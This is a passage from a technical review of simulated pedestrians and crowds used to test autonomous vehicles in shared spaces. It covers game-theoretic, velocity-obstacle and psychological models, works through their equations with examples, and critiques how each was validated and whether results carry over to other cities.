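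Ahmed, Johora and Müller (2019), in *Investigating the Role of Pedestrian Groups in Shared Spaces through Simulation Modeling*, added groups that can split. The front half of a family may cross while the rest wait, and the two halves then rejoin. In the Grenoble model, a group normally makes a single decision, so a vehicle tested there would seldom encounter a group where half have crossed and the rest are still waiting.

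### One small game, solved

In the table below, the first number in each pair is the car's payoff and the second is the pedestrian's. All the numbers are invented.

| | Pedestrian continues | Pedestrian slows | Pedestrian deviates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Car continues** | −100, −100 | 4, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **Car slows** | 3, 4 | −50, −50 | 3, 0 |

The solution works backwards from the pedestrian's reply. If the car continues, her best reply is to deviate, which gives her 2 and the car 4. If the car slows, her best reply is to continue, which gives her 4 and the car 3. The car gets more by continuing, so it continues and she walks round behind it.

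Johora and Müller adjust the payoffs to the situation, for example when a driver is already stopping for somebody else. In Hamburg, such drivers tended to stop for the next person too, and the fitted model adds 2 to the car's payoff for slowing. That raises the 3 in the table to 5, so the car now slows and the pedestrian crosses first. In Dalian, such drivers were less likely to stop for the next person, so Johora and Müller subtract 2 instead. The 3 falls to 1 and the car drives on.

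The choice of leader can matter just as much. If the pedestrian led the original game, she would continue, because the car would rather slow down than hit her. In real encounters, it is seldom clear who is leading.

Because the follower always knows what the leader has chosen, the game never ends with both going or both waiting. Real people do misread each other, and they may misread a vehicle more often when it has no driver to look at. The simulator also runs only one game for each conflict, so the pedestrian does not choose again if the vehicle does something unexpected. A developer would have to change that to test driving software, since the software's actions will not come from the simulator's payoff table.

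### Letting each side decide alone

Pascucci, Rinke and colleagues (2017), in *A discrete choice model for solving conflict situations between pedestrians and vehicles*, avoid the assumption that each side knows what the other will do. Their model gives the driver and the pedestrian separate probabilities for three reactions. A pedestrian may do nothing, react prudently by giving way, or react aggressively by cutting across sooner. The probabilities follow from this equation:

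ln(P(reaction) / P(no reaction)) = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is something measurable, such as the pedestrian's speed or how near the two will come if neither reacts, and each β is a weight fitted to recordings. For a prudent pedestrian, the weight on that distance is −0.497, so each extra metre multiplies the odds of giving way, compared with not reacting, by e^(−0.497), or about 0.61. Each side decides alone, so both may give way at once, which Pascucci and colleagues describe as quite common in shared space. An AV must be able to get out of such a standoff, but the Clausthal game would never produce one.

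Pascucci and colleagues fitted their model to the Hamburg recordings that Johora and Müller also used. The site is a 63 m stretch of street beside Bergedorf railway station, with a speed limit of 20 km/h. Vehicles have legal priority over people crossing, but drivers often let them go first, so a simulator that followed the law would often be wrong about who goes first.

Two cameras filmed the street on a Saturday afternoon in April 2016, and the researchers tracked everyone by hand at half-second intervals through the busiest 30 minutes. They counted 1,115 pedestrians and 331 vehicles, or about 660 vehicles an hour. That is six times the flow at which British adults treated a shared surface as an ordinary road, so the Hamburg data are better evidence about crossing a busy street than about strolling around a square.

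On instants held back for validation, the model predicted the wrong reaction for 23.1% of drivers and 31.3% of pedestrians. Always guessing the most common reaction would have been wrong 44% and 60% of the time. But each of the 409 recorded conflicts supplied about seven instants. If instants from the same conflict were used for both fitting and validation, the test was easier than predicting reactions in a new conflict.

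Many of the errors involved courtesy, such as a driver slowing for someone who was still standing at the side. Others reflected differences between people. Some older pedestrians, for example, wait when they could safely cross. Pascucci and colleagues warn that results from one site don't ensure the model will work elsewhere.

### How the Clausthal researchers fitted their model

In *On Intercultural Transferability and Calibration of Heterogeneous Shared Space Motion Models*, Johora and Müller (2022) used 66% of 104 encounters from the Hamburg recordings for calibration and kept the other 34% for validation.

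Johora and Müller used a genetic algorithm to search for the best parameters. The algorithm starts with random sets of values, runs the simulator with each set and scores the results against the recordings. It then combines the best sets, makes small random changes and repeats the process. Johora and Müller first fitted the strength and range of the forces and the safety distances, scoring each set by how far simulated road users were from the real ones. They then fitted the weights in the payoff table, scoring each set by how often simulated road users made the same decision as the real ones.

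In the validation encounters, the model matched 88% of drivers' decisions and 84% of pedestrians'. But 52 of the 58 pedestrian decisions were to continue, so a model in which pedestrians always continued would have matched 90%.

In six of the nine mismatches, the simulated pedestrian slowed down where the real one kept walking. This is also a concern, because a vehicle tested in the simulation would meet pedestrians who wait more often than those in Hamburg do.

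### From Hamburg to Dalian

Johora and Müller then ran the model on 37 encounters between cars and crowds in Dalian, first unchanged and then with adjustments.

| Error in position (ADE) | Hamburg | Dalian, unchanged | Dalian, adjusted by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, average | 1.70 m | 5.61 m | 3.69 m |
| Pedestrians, standard deviation | 1.29 m | 9.49 m | 1.68 m |
| Cars, average | 4.63 m | 6.90 m | 4.77 m |

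The very large standard deviation in the middle column means a few simulated pedestrians ended up far from the real ones. Here the simulated cars and pedestrians react to each other, unlike in the Grenoble tests, where the car replayed its path. One wrong decision can therefore send both off course. If a simulated car stops where the real one drove on, the distance between the two cars keeps growing.

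The Hamburg column covers all 104 encounters, including those used for calibration, so it understates the model's error there and exaggerates how much accuracy the model loses elsewhere. But this overlap alone can't easily explain a pedestrian error more than three times as large.

Johora and Müller found several differences in behaviour that help explain it. Road users in Dalian kept less distance from one another. Drivers gave way more often in Hamburg, whereas in Dalian the pedestrians usually stopped or went round, unless they were walking very fast. To adjust the model, the researchers rewrote parts of the payoff table, shortened the safety distance and the range of view, and removed the rule that made cars brake for people already in front of them.

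These changes removed nearly all of the extra error for cars. For pedestrians, the position error was still more than twice that in Hamburg, and the speed error, which had risen by about half in the move to Dalian, got slightly worse. Johora and Müller call the improvement satisfactory, but they worked out the adjustments from the Dalian recordings and measured the improvement on the same ones. This procedure calibrates the model but doesn't show how well it would perform on new encounters in Dalian.

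### Different people or a different place?

The two sites differed in much more than culture, though the study's title refers to intercultural transfer. One is a busy shopping street with a speed limit of 20 km/h, and the other is a roundabout and an intersection on a university campus, with larger crowds in each encounter. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of Chinese traffic habits from the effects of a student population, crowding or road layout. A developer moving a simulator from one German city to another could have some of the same problems.

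Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan*, come closer to separating the effect of the people from the effect of the place. They analysed an experiment in which 60 people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo crossed the same two-lane street in virtual reality, with cars approaching at 30 km/h. The Tokyo participants waited longer, with a median of 12.7 seconds compared with 9.5 in Saarbrücken. Among people who had already let more than five gaps pass, those in Tokyo accepted gaps about 0.4 seconds longer on average.

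The two groups also reacted differently to other pedestrians crossing. When virtual pedestrians beside them crossed in a risky four-second gap, the median gap that the German participants accepted fell from 6.5 to 5.5 seconds, while the median in Tokyo stayed at 6.5.

These differences are real but modest. Even when trained and tested within one country, the best models predicted the gap a person chose with an average error of just over a second, more than twice the 0.4-second difference between the countries. The street had ordinary lanes, and the cars kept a constant speed except at a zebra crossing, so the experiment provides little evidence about negotiation. It suggests that layout, crowding and the behaviour of local drivers may account for much of what changed between Hamburg and Dalian.

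### Testing in one city and deploying in another

The vehicle in *Uncertainty-Aware DRL for Autonomous Vehicle Crowd Navigation in Shared Space* learned to drive in a simulator built entirely from the Hamburg recordings. In the test scenarios it reached its goal 95% of the time and hit someone 2% of the time, or in about one scenario out of 62. Those scenarios were not used in training, but they came from the same street and the same recording as the training scenarios. The result therefore supports a claim about Hamburg-Bergedorf on a busy Saturday, and the move to Dalian is a reason not to generalize it further.

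A vehicle moved to a new city may be too cautious or not cautious enough, depending on how pedestrians behave in each place. A vehicle trained among pedestrians who behave as they do in Dalian can learn to keep going, because people usually stop or walk round it. In Hamburg, it would then keep driving towards people who expect it to slow down, and could injure someone. A vehicle trained in Hamburg and sent to Dalian would more likely be too cautious. It might stop repeatedly for people who were about to walk round it, which would mostly cause delay.

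A developer can reduce the danger by testing the vehicle against several sets of parameters, including some from places where pedestrians rarely give way. This helps find failures, but it does not give a collision rate for the new city.

None of this work covers cyclists. Pascucci and colleagues found so few on the Hamburg street that they left them out, and Johora and Müller list them as future work. A good result in the Clausthal simulator is therefore not evidence of how a vehicle will behave around bicycles, wherever the developer deploys it.

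### What refitting costs

The obvious response is for the developer to refit the model in each new city. *On the Generalizability of Motion Models for Road Users*, by Johora, Yang and colleagues, supports this. They fitted an extended version of the model to data from Hamburg, Dalian and the Ohio car park, and report that it reproduced a wide range of encounters across the three sites. Allowing for different kinds of pedestrians and drivers improved it further.

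In a preliminary version of that study, the average pedestrian error after refitting was 0.75 m in Hamburg, 0.71 m in Dalian and 0.58 m in Ohio. A model using forces alone, also refitted at each site, gave errors of 1.12, 1.50 and 1.19 m. The researchers scaled these errors to a standard path length, so they are not comparable with the 1.70 m and 5.61 m in the transfer study. In Dalian, the refitting gave no weight to whether a driver was already stopping for somebody else, the factor whose sign Johora and Müller had reversed by hand. Evidently, a few dozen encounters are not a very reliable basis for inferring a city's habits.

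So refitting works, but it needs recordings from every new site, and Li and colleagues note that the few recordings of real shared spaces are still small. Software can do much of the tracking that Pascucci and colleagues did by hand, but somebody still has to install cameras, wait for enough conflicts and keep some of them back for validation. Even the busiest half-hour in Hamburg contained too few conflicts between cars for Johora and Müller to fit the part of the game that covers them. Rare behaviour, such as a pedestrian walking out without looking, would take far longer to record. A model fitted to recordings from a Saturday afternoon may also be wrong for the same site at other times, such as a Monday morning.

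Learned models also need local data. Golchoubian and colleagues describe a hybrid in which a neural network predicts everyone's path, and the Clausthal forces and game take over when those paths conflict. The hybrid did better than either part alone, but the network has to learn from recordings. Another approach is to build a simulated pedestrian that developers can adapt to local norms, which is one of the aims of *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026).

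Another problem is that local recordings made before an AV arrives show only how people behave around human drivers. If pedestrians in Hamburg walk on because they can see a driver slowing and nodding to them, simulated pedestrians refitted to those recordings will walk on just as confidently in front of a vehicle with no driver. To find out whether real pedestrians would do the same, the developer needs recordings of people around the AV itself, and so has to put it on the street before the model is ready.

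## SUMMIT: driving through dense traffic that follows no rules

Unlike the Clausthal simulator, SUMMIT includes cyclists, who share the streets with pedestrians, motorcycles, cars and buses. Researchers at the National University of Singapore built it on top of CARLA. It comes with a planner, a program that decides how a vehicle should drive, so the work covers both how a simulated crowd moves and how well an AV gets through it. Its main weakness is that the planner predicts people's movements with the same motion model that moves them in the test.

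### Real streets, simulated crowds

*SUMMIT* (Cai, Lee and colleagues, 2019) takes street plans from OpenStreetMap, a free online map, and converts each into a network of lanes for vehicles and a network of pavements for pedestrians. The simulator then fills these networks with road users. The three test sites are a junction at Meskel Square in Addis Ababa, the Magic Roundabout in Swindon, England, and a highway in Singapore. Each holds 120 road users, and the simulator adds another whenever one leaves, so the traffic stays dense.

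The researchers call this traffic "unregulated" because drivers cut in, overtake and compete for space. Unlike in a shared space, though, vehicles still follow lanes, and pedestrians mostly walk along the edge of the road and occasionally cross it. A developer who wanted to test an AV in an unmarked square would have to supply the routes that people take across it.

To judge whether the crowd was realistic, Cai and colleagues compared pictures of it with pictures of the real sites. They also compared it with a simpler simulation in which vehicles follow the centre of their lane and adjust only their speed. Over 20 minutes, SUMMIT's traffic moved faster and jammed less. This shows that SUMMIT's road users coordinate better than those in the simpler simulation, but real junctions jam too, and neither comparison used speeds or gaps measured from real traffic. The simulator also deletes road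 users who have been stuck for a long time, so a standoff that a real AV would have to resolve can disappear.

### Choosing the nearest allowed velocity

SUMMIT's motion model is called GAMMA, and it works with velocities where the social force model works with forces. At each time step, every road user has a preferred velocity, which points along their route at the speed they would like to travel. GAMMA gives them the closest velocity that satisfies three conditions:

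v_new = the v in K ∩ G ∩ C that minimises ‖v − v_preferred‖

- K contains the velocities that the road user can physically follow.
- G contains the velocities that avoid a collision with anyone nearby for the next τ seconds.
- C contains the velocities that fit the road. For example, a car 1.5 m from the opposite lane may drift towards it at no more than 0.5 m/s if it is to stay out of that lane for three seconds.

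In an unmarked square, C would contain few restrictions, and most of the work would fall to G.

G depends on the velocity obstacle. For two road users A and B, this is the set of all velocities of A relative to B that would make them collide within τ seconds:

VO = {v : t·v lies inside B ⊖ A for some t between 0 and τ}

Here B ⊖ A is the outline of B, placed where B is relative to A and enlarged by the size of A, so that A can be treated as a point. If the current relative velocity lies inside the velocity obstacle, the two are on course to collide. GAMMA then finds u, the smallest change that moves the relative velocity to the edge of the obstacle. A makes a fraction γ of this change to avoid the collision, and B makes the rest.

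The crowd model ORCA gives every walker half the work of avoiding a collision (γ = 0.5). *PORCA* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2018) changed this for encounters with vehicles, because a pedestrian can step sideways and a car cannot. The pedestrian's share rises linearly from 50% at a distance of 1.5 m to 95% at the point of contact. *GAMMA* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2019) also varies the share with distance, but lets the rate of change differ between road users. It also limits each road user's attention to others inside a half-circle in front and another, no larger, behind.

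The simulated pedestrian does more of the avoiding as the vehicle comes closer. This is plausible, but it could teach software trained in this crowd to push through.

### One pedestrian and one car

In an invented encounter, a woman walks straight ahead at 1 m/s while a small car approaches from her left at 4 m/s. The car's centre is 10 m to her left and 3 m ahead of her. The car is 3.5 m long and 1.5 m wide, and the woman takes up a square with 0.5 m sides. Adding her dimensions to the car's gives a rectangle of 4 m by 2 m, so she can be treated as a point.

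Relative to the car, she moves towards it at 4 m/s and forwards at 1 m/s, or a quarter of a metre forwards for every metre towards the car. Any ratio between one sixth and one half leads into the rectangle, so her relative velocity is inside the velocity obstacle, and the front corner of the car will hit her after two seconds.

She can get out of the velocity obstacle by passing in front of the car or behind it. Passing in front requires a change of 0.89 m/s in relative velocity and passing behind requires only 0.33 m/s, so GAMMA chooses to let the car go first. Nearly all of that change is in her walking direction. Either she slows down or the car veers away from her, and γ determines how much each of them does:

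| Her share (γ) | Her new speed | Car's sideways speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| 0.5 | 0.84 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
| 0.8 | 0.74 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| 0.95 | 0.69 m/s | 0.02 m/s |

The car cannot slide sideways, so it has to steer. With equal shares, it turns by about two degrees.

In every row, the rear corner of the car passes the woman with no room to spare, because GAMMA calculates the smallest change that prevents contact. Real people usually want more room. The Grenoble model has a danger margin for this reason, whereas Luo and colleagues list "social comfort zones" as a possible later addition to GAMMA. SUMMIT may therefore be unreliable for measuring how narrowly an AV misses people.

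In the same example, suppose the car does half the work of avoiding a collision and leaves the other half to the woman, but she is looking at her phone and does none. If neither adjusts again, she walks into the side of the car after 2.4 seconds. In the simulation, the car recalculates and corrects its course at every step, but each correction still leaves part of the work to her.

### How a cyclist differs from a pedestrian

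GAMMA uses the same equations for all road users and changes only the shape and the set K. A pedestrian can immediately move in any direction, but a bicycle, like a car, has to steer and cannot move sideways.

To find K for bicycles, the researchers simulate a bicycle trying to follow many velocities that vary in speed and in angle from straight ahead. For each velocity, they record how far the bicycle strays from the path it would take if it followed that velocity exactly. At each angle, K extends to the highest speed at which this error stays below a fixed limit. They do this once for each type of road user, including buses and motorcycles, before any traffic simulation starts.

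GAMMA represents road users as polygons, whereas many older models represent them all as discs. A disc that encloses a bicycle 1.8 m long and 0.6 m wide must be 1.9 m across, so simulated traffic would keep 65 cm further from the bicycle's side than its real shape requires. In a dense crowd, this closes gaps that real cyclists ride through.

Luo and colleagues tested how much each feature helped by removing it and predicting paths at a crossing in China where the traffic included bicycles. The average displacement error was 0.64 m with the full model, 0.84 m when they replaced the polygons with discs, and 0.68 m when they let everyone move in any direction.

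These averages combine pedestrians, bicycles, motorcycles, electric tricycles, cars, vans and buses, so they do not show how accurately GAMMA predicts cyclists. The model also measures departures from the preferred velocity the same way in every direction, so slowing by 1 m/s counts the same as moving sideways by 1 m/s, for both pedestrians and cyclists. But a cyclist who stops has to put a foot down and then work to get moving again, so real cyclists may swerve or keep going where simulated ones wait.

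### Predicting recorded paths

The researchers tested GAMMA by having it predict the next 4.8 seconds of each road user's path in recorded scenes. Five scenes contained only pedestrians. The researchers also made two recordings of mixed traffic, one at the crossing without traffic lights in China and one on a campus plaza where many pedestrians walked around a scooter.

| Recordings | ADE | FDE |
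|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians only, average of five scenes | 0.37 m | 0.85 m |
| Mixed crossing in China | 0.64 m | 1.77 m |
| Average of the crossing and the campus plaza | 0.48 m | 1.31 m |

The last two rows imply errors of about 0.32 m and 0.85 m on the plaza, the place most like a shared space. On the pedestrian recordings, a social force model had an ADE of 0.55 m and PORCA had 0.39 m. GAMMA's advantage over PORCA was larger in mixed traffic, where shape and steering matter more.

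These are good prediction results, but a final displacement error (FDE) of 1.77 m at 4.8 seconds is about the width of a car. An error of that size can place the predicted cyclist beside the vehicle when the real one is in front of it.

Some of the recorded paths were also easy to predict. Outside a hotel, where most people walked in straight lines, a straight-line fit had an ADE of 0.39 m, compared with 0.72 m for Social GAN, a neural network that predicts pedestrians' paths. GAMMA's was 0.28 m. Because a straight line fits these paths so well, they provide little evidence about how people negotiate.

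Another problem is that SUMMIT runs GAMMA in a different form from the one the researchers validated. In the prediction tests, GAMMA used each road user's recent movement to estimate how far they paid attention, how much of the avoiding they did and whether they intended to keep their velocity or their acceleration constant. A newly created simulated pedestrian has no past movement, so someone has to choose those values. SUMMIT also takes routes from the street map, because Cai and colleagues found that simulated road users otherwise headed straight for their goals and got trapped. The tests are therefore better evidence that GAMMA can predict people whom a vehicle has already been watching than that a crowd generated from nothing behaves like a real one.

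### Why the best of 20 guesses misleads

Some predictors produce many possible paths for each person. Researchers commonly take 20 paths from such a model and score only the one closest to what the person did. In *SUMMIT*, a longer account of the simulator, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2020) used this method for one comparison because the published results for rival models used it. Scored this way, GAMMA's average ADE on pedestrians fell from 0.37 m to 0.33 m.

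They also called the method "meaningless" for driving, because nobody knows which guess is best until the person has moved. If a man at the edge of a square could walk in any direction, a model that scatters 20 guesses across the square will usually have one near where he ends up. The model scores well, but a car cannot use its guesses to decide whether to brake.

To measure the effect, the researchers averaged Social GAN's 20 guesses and scored the average. In mixed traffic, its ADE rose from 0.76 m to 0.97 m. But averaging is also flawed, because if ten guesses show the man crossing and ten show him waiting, the average puts him halfway into the car's path, where none of the guesses put him.

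The best of the 20 guesses matters even less for a simulated crowd. The vehicle under test meets whichever behaviour the simulator generates, so all 20 guesses need to be plausible, and crossing and waiting need to occur about as often as they do on the street.

### Estimating who is paying attention

SUMMIT's planner is called Context-POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a way of choosing actions when some facts are hidden. The simulator gives the vehicle everyone's position and velocity, but not which route each person intends to take or whether they are attentive or distracted. The planner predicts that attentive people will avoid the vehicle as GAMMA describes and that distracted people will continue along their route at their current speed.

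At first, the planner treats all the possibilities as equally likely. At each step, it uses GAMMA to predict where the person would be under each one, compares the predictions with the person's actual position, and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. The better a possibility predicted the new position, the more probable it becomes.

In the encounter with the small car, after a third of a second, an attentive woman who makes half of the change needed to avoid a collision would be 5.5 cm from where a distracted one would be. If she continues at full speed and the planner allows for random variation with a standard deviation of 5 cm, the probability that she is distracted rises from 50% to about 65%. If the next two steps provide equally strong evidence, it reaches about 86% after one second, by which time the car is 4 m closer. Attentive people in GAMMA make only the smallest necessary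 change, so they can be hard to distinguish from distracted ones until the vehicle is near.

The planner then searches a tree of possible futures. At each step the vehicle can accelerate at 3 m/s², keep its speed or brake at 3 m/s², and its top speed is 6 m/s. A separate program steers. Three times a second, the planner samples some of the ways people might move, works out which sequence of actions has the best expected result, and carries out the first action.

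The way results are scored determines how cautious the vehicle is. The penalty for a collision at speed v is 3,000 × (v² + 0.5) points, and the penalty for standing still is one point per step. A collision at 6 m/s therefore carries a penalty of 109,500 points, the same as standing still for about ten hours. With these penalties, the vehicle can make progress through a dense crowd only if the planner predicts that most people will make way.

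### A collision every eight minutes

Luo and colleagues compared the planner with two simpler ways of driving. In one, GAMMA controlled the vehicle as if it were another member of the crowd. In the other, called roll-out, the program tried out a few actions in simulation and assumed that afterwards the vehicle would follow a fixed rule based on its distance from others. The published figures are collisions per step, and Cai and colleagues define a step as a third of a second. If each counted collision is a separate event, the results are:

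| Driving program | Collisions per step | Average speed | Time per collision | Distance per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll-out | 0.00095 | 2.1 m/s | 5.8 minutes | 0.7 km |
| GAMMA | 0.002 | 5.53 m/s | 2.8 minutes | 0.9 km |
| Context-POMDP | 0.00069 | 4.53 m/s | 8.1 minutes | 2.2 km |

The planner did best, driving more than twice as fast as roll-out with fewer collisions. Luo and colleagues describe roll-out as overly conservative, but it collided more often per kilometre than either of the others.

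They also conclude that Context-POMDP "ensures safe, efficient, and smooth drives". That is too strong for a vehicle that collides every eight minutes. The simulated traffic is deliberately aggressive, so the collision rate doesn't estimate what would happen at the real Meskel Square. It also doesn't distinguish a scrape with a bus from a collision with a pedestrian. It supports the narrower claim that looking several steps ahead while allowing for distracted people works better in this crowd than reacting from moment to moment.

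With GAMMA, the vehicle followed the same avoidance rules as everyone around it and still had the most collisions. This crowd gives a developer plenty of failures to study, unlike the Grenoble crowd, which got out of the way of a cart that ignored it.

### The crowd and the planner share a model

GAMMA moves the simulated people, and Context-POMDP uses GAMMA to predict them. The planner is not given anyone's route or state of attention, but it has the correct equation for how attentive people avoid a vehicle, which it would not have on a real street.

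This probably matters most for people who fit neither of the planner's two categories. The Grenoble researchers saw people in Dalian run, hesitate and step back in front of cars. Someone who steps back is not continuing at a constant speed and may not be making the smallest change that avoids a collision. The planner would still have to model that person as some mixture of attentive and distracted, and predict their next second of movement from that mixture.

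GAMMA predicts recorded paths well, but this is weak evidence that its simulated crowd behaves like a real one, because a model could be badly wrong about who gives way and still score nearly as well. When Luo and colleagues fixed each person's share of the work of avoidance at one half, ADE at the Chinese crossing rose only from 0.64 m to 0.65 m and FDE did not change. Making everyone fully attentive also raised ADE by just 1 cm.

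The same weakness has a clearer effect in the earlier PORCA experiments. In one scenario, the vehicle had to drive 16 m through pedestrians who were standing still. A simple controller that waited for people to move failed to arrive in all 300 attempts. The planner that used PORCA always arrived, in 24 seconds on average, because it crept forward and the pedestrians gave way. PORCA also controlled those pedestrians, so they were certain to respond roughly as the planner predicted. Real people who are standing and talking might not notice the vehicle, or might choose not to move.

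In another scenario, with 150 people walking in different directions, the planner with PORCA took 74 seconds, and a version that predicted people would walk in straight lines took 105. Some of that advantage must come from accounting for interaction. The rest may come from predicting the crowd's movement with the same equations that simulate it, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

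Testing a planner on its own assumptions is still useful early in development. If it fails when its predictions are as good as they can be, the fault is in its search or its scoring of results, and the developer can fix it without involving real people. A good result is much less informative, because it shows only how the planner performs when its model of people is nearly correct.

Research on ordinary road traffic suggests that this can distort a comparison. nuPlan, a widely used test for planners, moves the other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule that adjusts each car's speed to the car in front. The same rule is also one of the planners under test, as *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) explains. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rule-based traffic with traffic learned from recordings. With the new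 traffic, learned planners looked better relative to the others.

The change in traffic may not explain the whole difference. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) notes that some of nuPlan's measures reward a vehicle for staying close to the recorded human driver's path. When the surrounding traffic reacts more, that path becomes harder to follow, and a planner can lose points without driving any worse. Even so, in SUMMIT as well, the ranking of planners can depend on what controls the surrounding traffic.

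A developer could check this by running Context-POMDP in a crowd that follows different rules, such as the Grenoble or Clausthal pedestrians. If its collision rate rose sharply, the result in SUMMIT would depend heavily on the shared model.

### Training in the same crowd

Later work used SUMMIT to train driving software as well as test it. The first version of the method, *LeTS-Drive* (2019), learned to imitate a planner that drove among simulated pedestrians, then used what it had learned to guide the planner's search. The paper lists new maps and new kinds of behaviour as unsolved problems.

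In *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Cai and Hsu (2021) had the planner and a neural network improve each other while driving among 110 simulated road users at Meskel Square. Training took about 20 hours. They then tested the system on maps of a Shanghai junction and a Singapore highway, neither of which it had encountered in training. They counted a near miss at each step where the estimated time to collision was less than 0.33 seconds.

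| On the two new maps | Steps with a near miss | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Planner without learning | 0.81% | 3.57 m/s |
| Trained at Meskel Square by reinforcement learning | 0.52% | 3.03 m/s |
| Trained again on the new maps | 0.49% | 3.20 m/s |

Training reduced near misses by about a third, and software trained on the Addis Ababa map did almost as well as software trained on the new maps. Some of the improvement came from driving more slowly, so near misses per metre travelled fell by only about a quarter.

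But GAMMA also controlled the road users in Shanghai and Singapore, so only the streets were new. The test therefore covers only half of what *LeTS-Drive* had left open. It does not test how the software handles a change in who gives way, like the one between Hamburg and Dalian.

The training runs also showed how easily software learns to drive badly. A network that learned only from its own experience became so cautious that it made little progress. Another, which learned from the planner's experience, drove too aggressively without the planner. Both learned in the same crowd, so realistic pedestrians alone would not guarantee sensible driving.

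Cai and Hsu acknowledge that errors in the planner's model can make its decisions worse, and that researchers still need to study how the gap between simulation and the real world affects safety. They suggest letting people control some or all of the simulated road users. This would keep the test physically safe and add behaviour not generated by GAMMA, although people controlling simulated road users have less reason to fear a car than people on a real street.

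SUMMIT has also helped to show why prediction scores on fixed recordings are a poor guide to driving performance. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) connected eight predictors to two planners, drove 50 scenarios with each predictor in each experiment, and scored the driving on safety, speed and smoothness. A predictor's average displacement error (ADE) on fixed recordings from the simulator had no significant correlation with how well the vehicle drove, but its ADE correlated strongly when measured while the vehicle was driving and people were reacting to it.

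When the more advanced planner had to keep up with the simulator in real time, it drove best with the simplest predictor, which assumes that everyone keeps their current velocity. That predictor took a thousandth of a second per prediction, while the most sophisticated ones took 24 times as long and left the planner less time to search. Tran and colleagues recommend judging predictors in a closed loop, but they note that SUMMIT's simulated road users still differ from real ones.

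### On a real plaza

The Singapore group has driven real vehicles among pedestrians, though not with Context-POMDP. In *Intention-Aware Online POMDP Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd*, Bai, Cai and colleagues (2015) tested a self-driving golf cart on a campus plaza. Their planner estimated where each person was going and chose a new speed about three times a second. It assumed people walked straight towards their goals, and it did not model how they might react to the cart. Bai and colleagues report that the cart drove safely and smoothly, which suggests that a vehicle can get through a campus crowd without a detailed model of how pedestrians avoid it.

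In 2018, Luo and colleagues tested the planner with PORCA on a robot scooter that crossed a plaza at their university, using laser scanners to detect pedestrians. The scooter reached its goal and avoided people in every trial. This is stronger evidence than any of the simulated results because PORCA was not controlling the people.

The evidence is also limited because Luo and colleagues say they ran the test "multiple times" but give no number. Even after 20 runs without a collision, the true rate could still be one collision in every seven runs, at the 95% confidence level. Their separate check of PORCA against real paths used only 46 recorded paths. PORCA predicted 80.4% of them to within an average of 0.4 m, compared with 76.0% for ORCA, a difference of two paths.

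The scooter's top speed was 1 m/s, slower than most people walk, so anyone could get out of its way even if the planner had misjudged them. The vehicle in SUMMIT drives at up to 6 m/s among bicycles, cars and buses. Braking at 3 m/s², it needs 6 m to stop from that speed, compared with 17 cm from 1 m/s. If the planner is wrong about whether someone will step aside, the scooter might have to pause briefly, but the vehicle travelling at 6 m/s may already be too close to stop in time.

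## The Leeds experiment: the pedestrian a car is tuned against changes the car

In SUMMIT, the same motion model moved the crowd and predicted its movement, and nobody measured how much the planner's results depended on that model. A small University of Leeds experiment gives some idea of how much the choice of simulated pedestrian can matter. In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) tuned one setting of a simulated car three times, each time against different simulated pedestrians, and the three resulting cars drove differently. The car tuned against pedestrians designed to cause trouble lost five times as much time per encounter as the one tuned against the riskiest members of a more human-like population.

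The encounters took place at a zebra crossing without traffic lights, so the results apply to shared spaces only indirectly.

### A pedestrian who can misjudge the car

Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration*, built the human-like pedestrian, COMMOTIONS, from psychological theories of perception and decision-making. This pedestrian sees a car's position with a random error, whereas simulated people in the Grenoble model and GAMMA know exactly where a nearby vehicle is. The model combines the pedestrian's successive glimpses into an estimate of the car's position and speed, using a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. It then picks at random from the positions and speeds still compatible with what the pedestrian has seen.

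She next compares a few possible changes to her walking speed. For each one, the model estimates the value of crossing before the car and of crossing after it, where progress raises the value and effort lowers it. It weights these values by the probability that the driver will give way, which she judges from how the car has moved so far and from what would suit the driver.

She doesn't act on a single estimate. The model keeps a running value for each option:

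new running value = (1 − Δt/T) × old running value + (Δt/T) × latest estimate

Here Δt is the length of a time step and T sets how slowly she decides. She changes speed only when the running value of doing so exceeds that of carrying on by more than a set threshold. Suppose T is 0.5 seconds and the threshold is 0.2. If crossing now is better than waiting by 0.4, she sets off after 0.35 seconds. If it is better by only 0.25, she takes 0.8 seconds, and below 0.2 she stays where she is. Close decisions therefore take longer, as they do for real people.

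The errors in perception also make her hesitate. She is as likely to underestimate the car's distance as to overestimate it, but if the car arrives sooner than she expected, it may hit her, whereas if it arrives later, she has only wasted a moment. Averaging over these possibilities, she rates slowing down more highly than she would if she could see perfectly.

Each set of parameters represents one individual, with their own eyesight and threshold for acting. The same individual can cross in one run and wait in the next, because the errors differ each time.

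### Checked on who goes first

Markkula and colleagues chose the model's structure because it could reproduce five behaviours known from real traffic, such as starting to cross before a braking car has stopped. They narrowed the choice further with data from 60 people crossing a virtual road. To validate the model, they used a second experiment in which 32 pairs of people met in linked simulators. One person sat in a driving simulator while the other walked in a room with the street projected on its walls and floor, and each could see the other in the virtual street. A tone signalled the pedestrian to step up to the kerb when the car was three to seven seconds away. The street had a zebra crossing in some trials.

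In the 1,280 encounters, the model predicted well how the time gap and the zebra crossing affected who went first. Nobody had fitted it to these encounters, so this was a real validation. *Modelling vehicle-pedestrian interactions at unsignalised locations employing game-theoretic models* (Kalantari, 2023) also compared behaviour in the linked simulators with traffic recorded by sensors in Leeds. Drivers and pedestrians communicated in similar ways in both, which suggests the simulators are a reasonable stand-in for the street.

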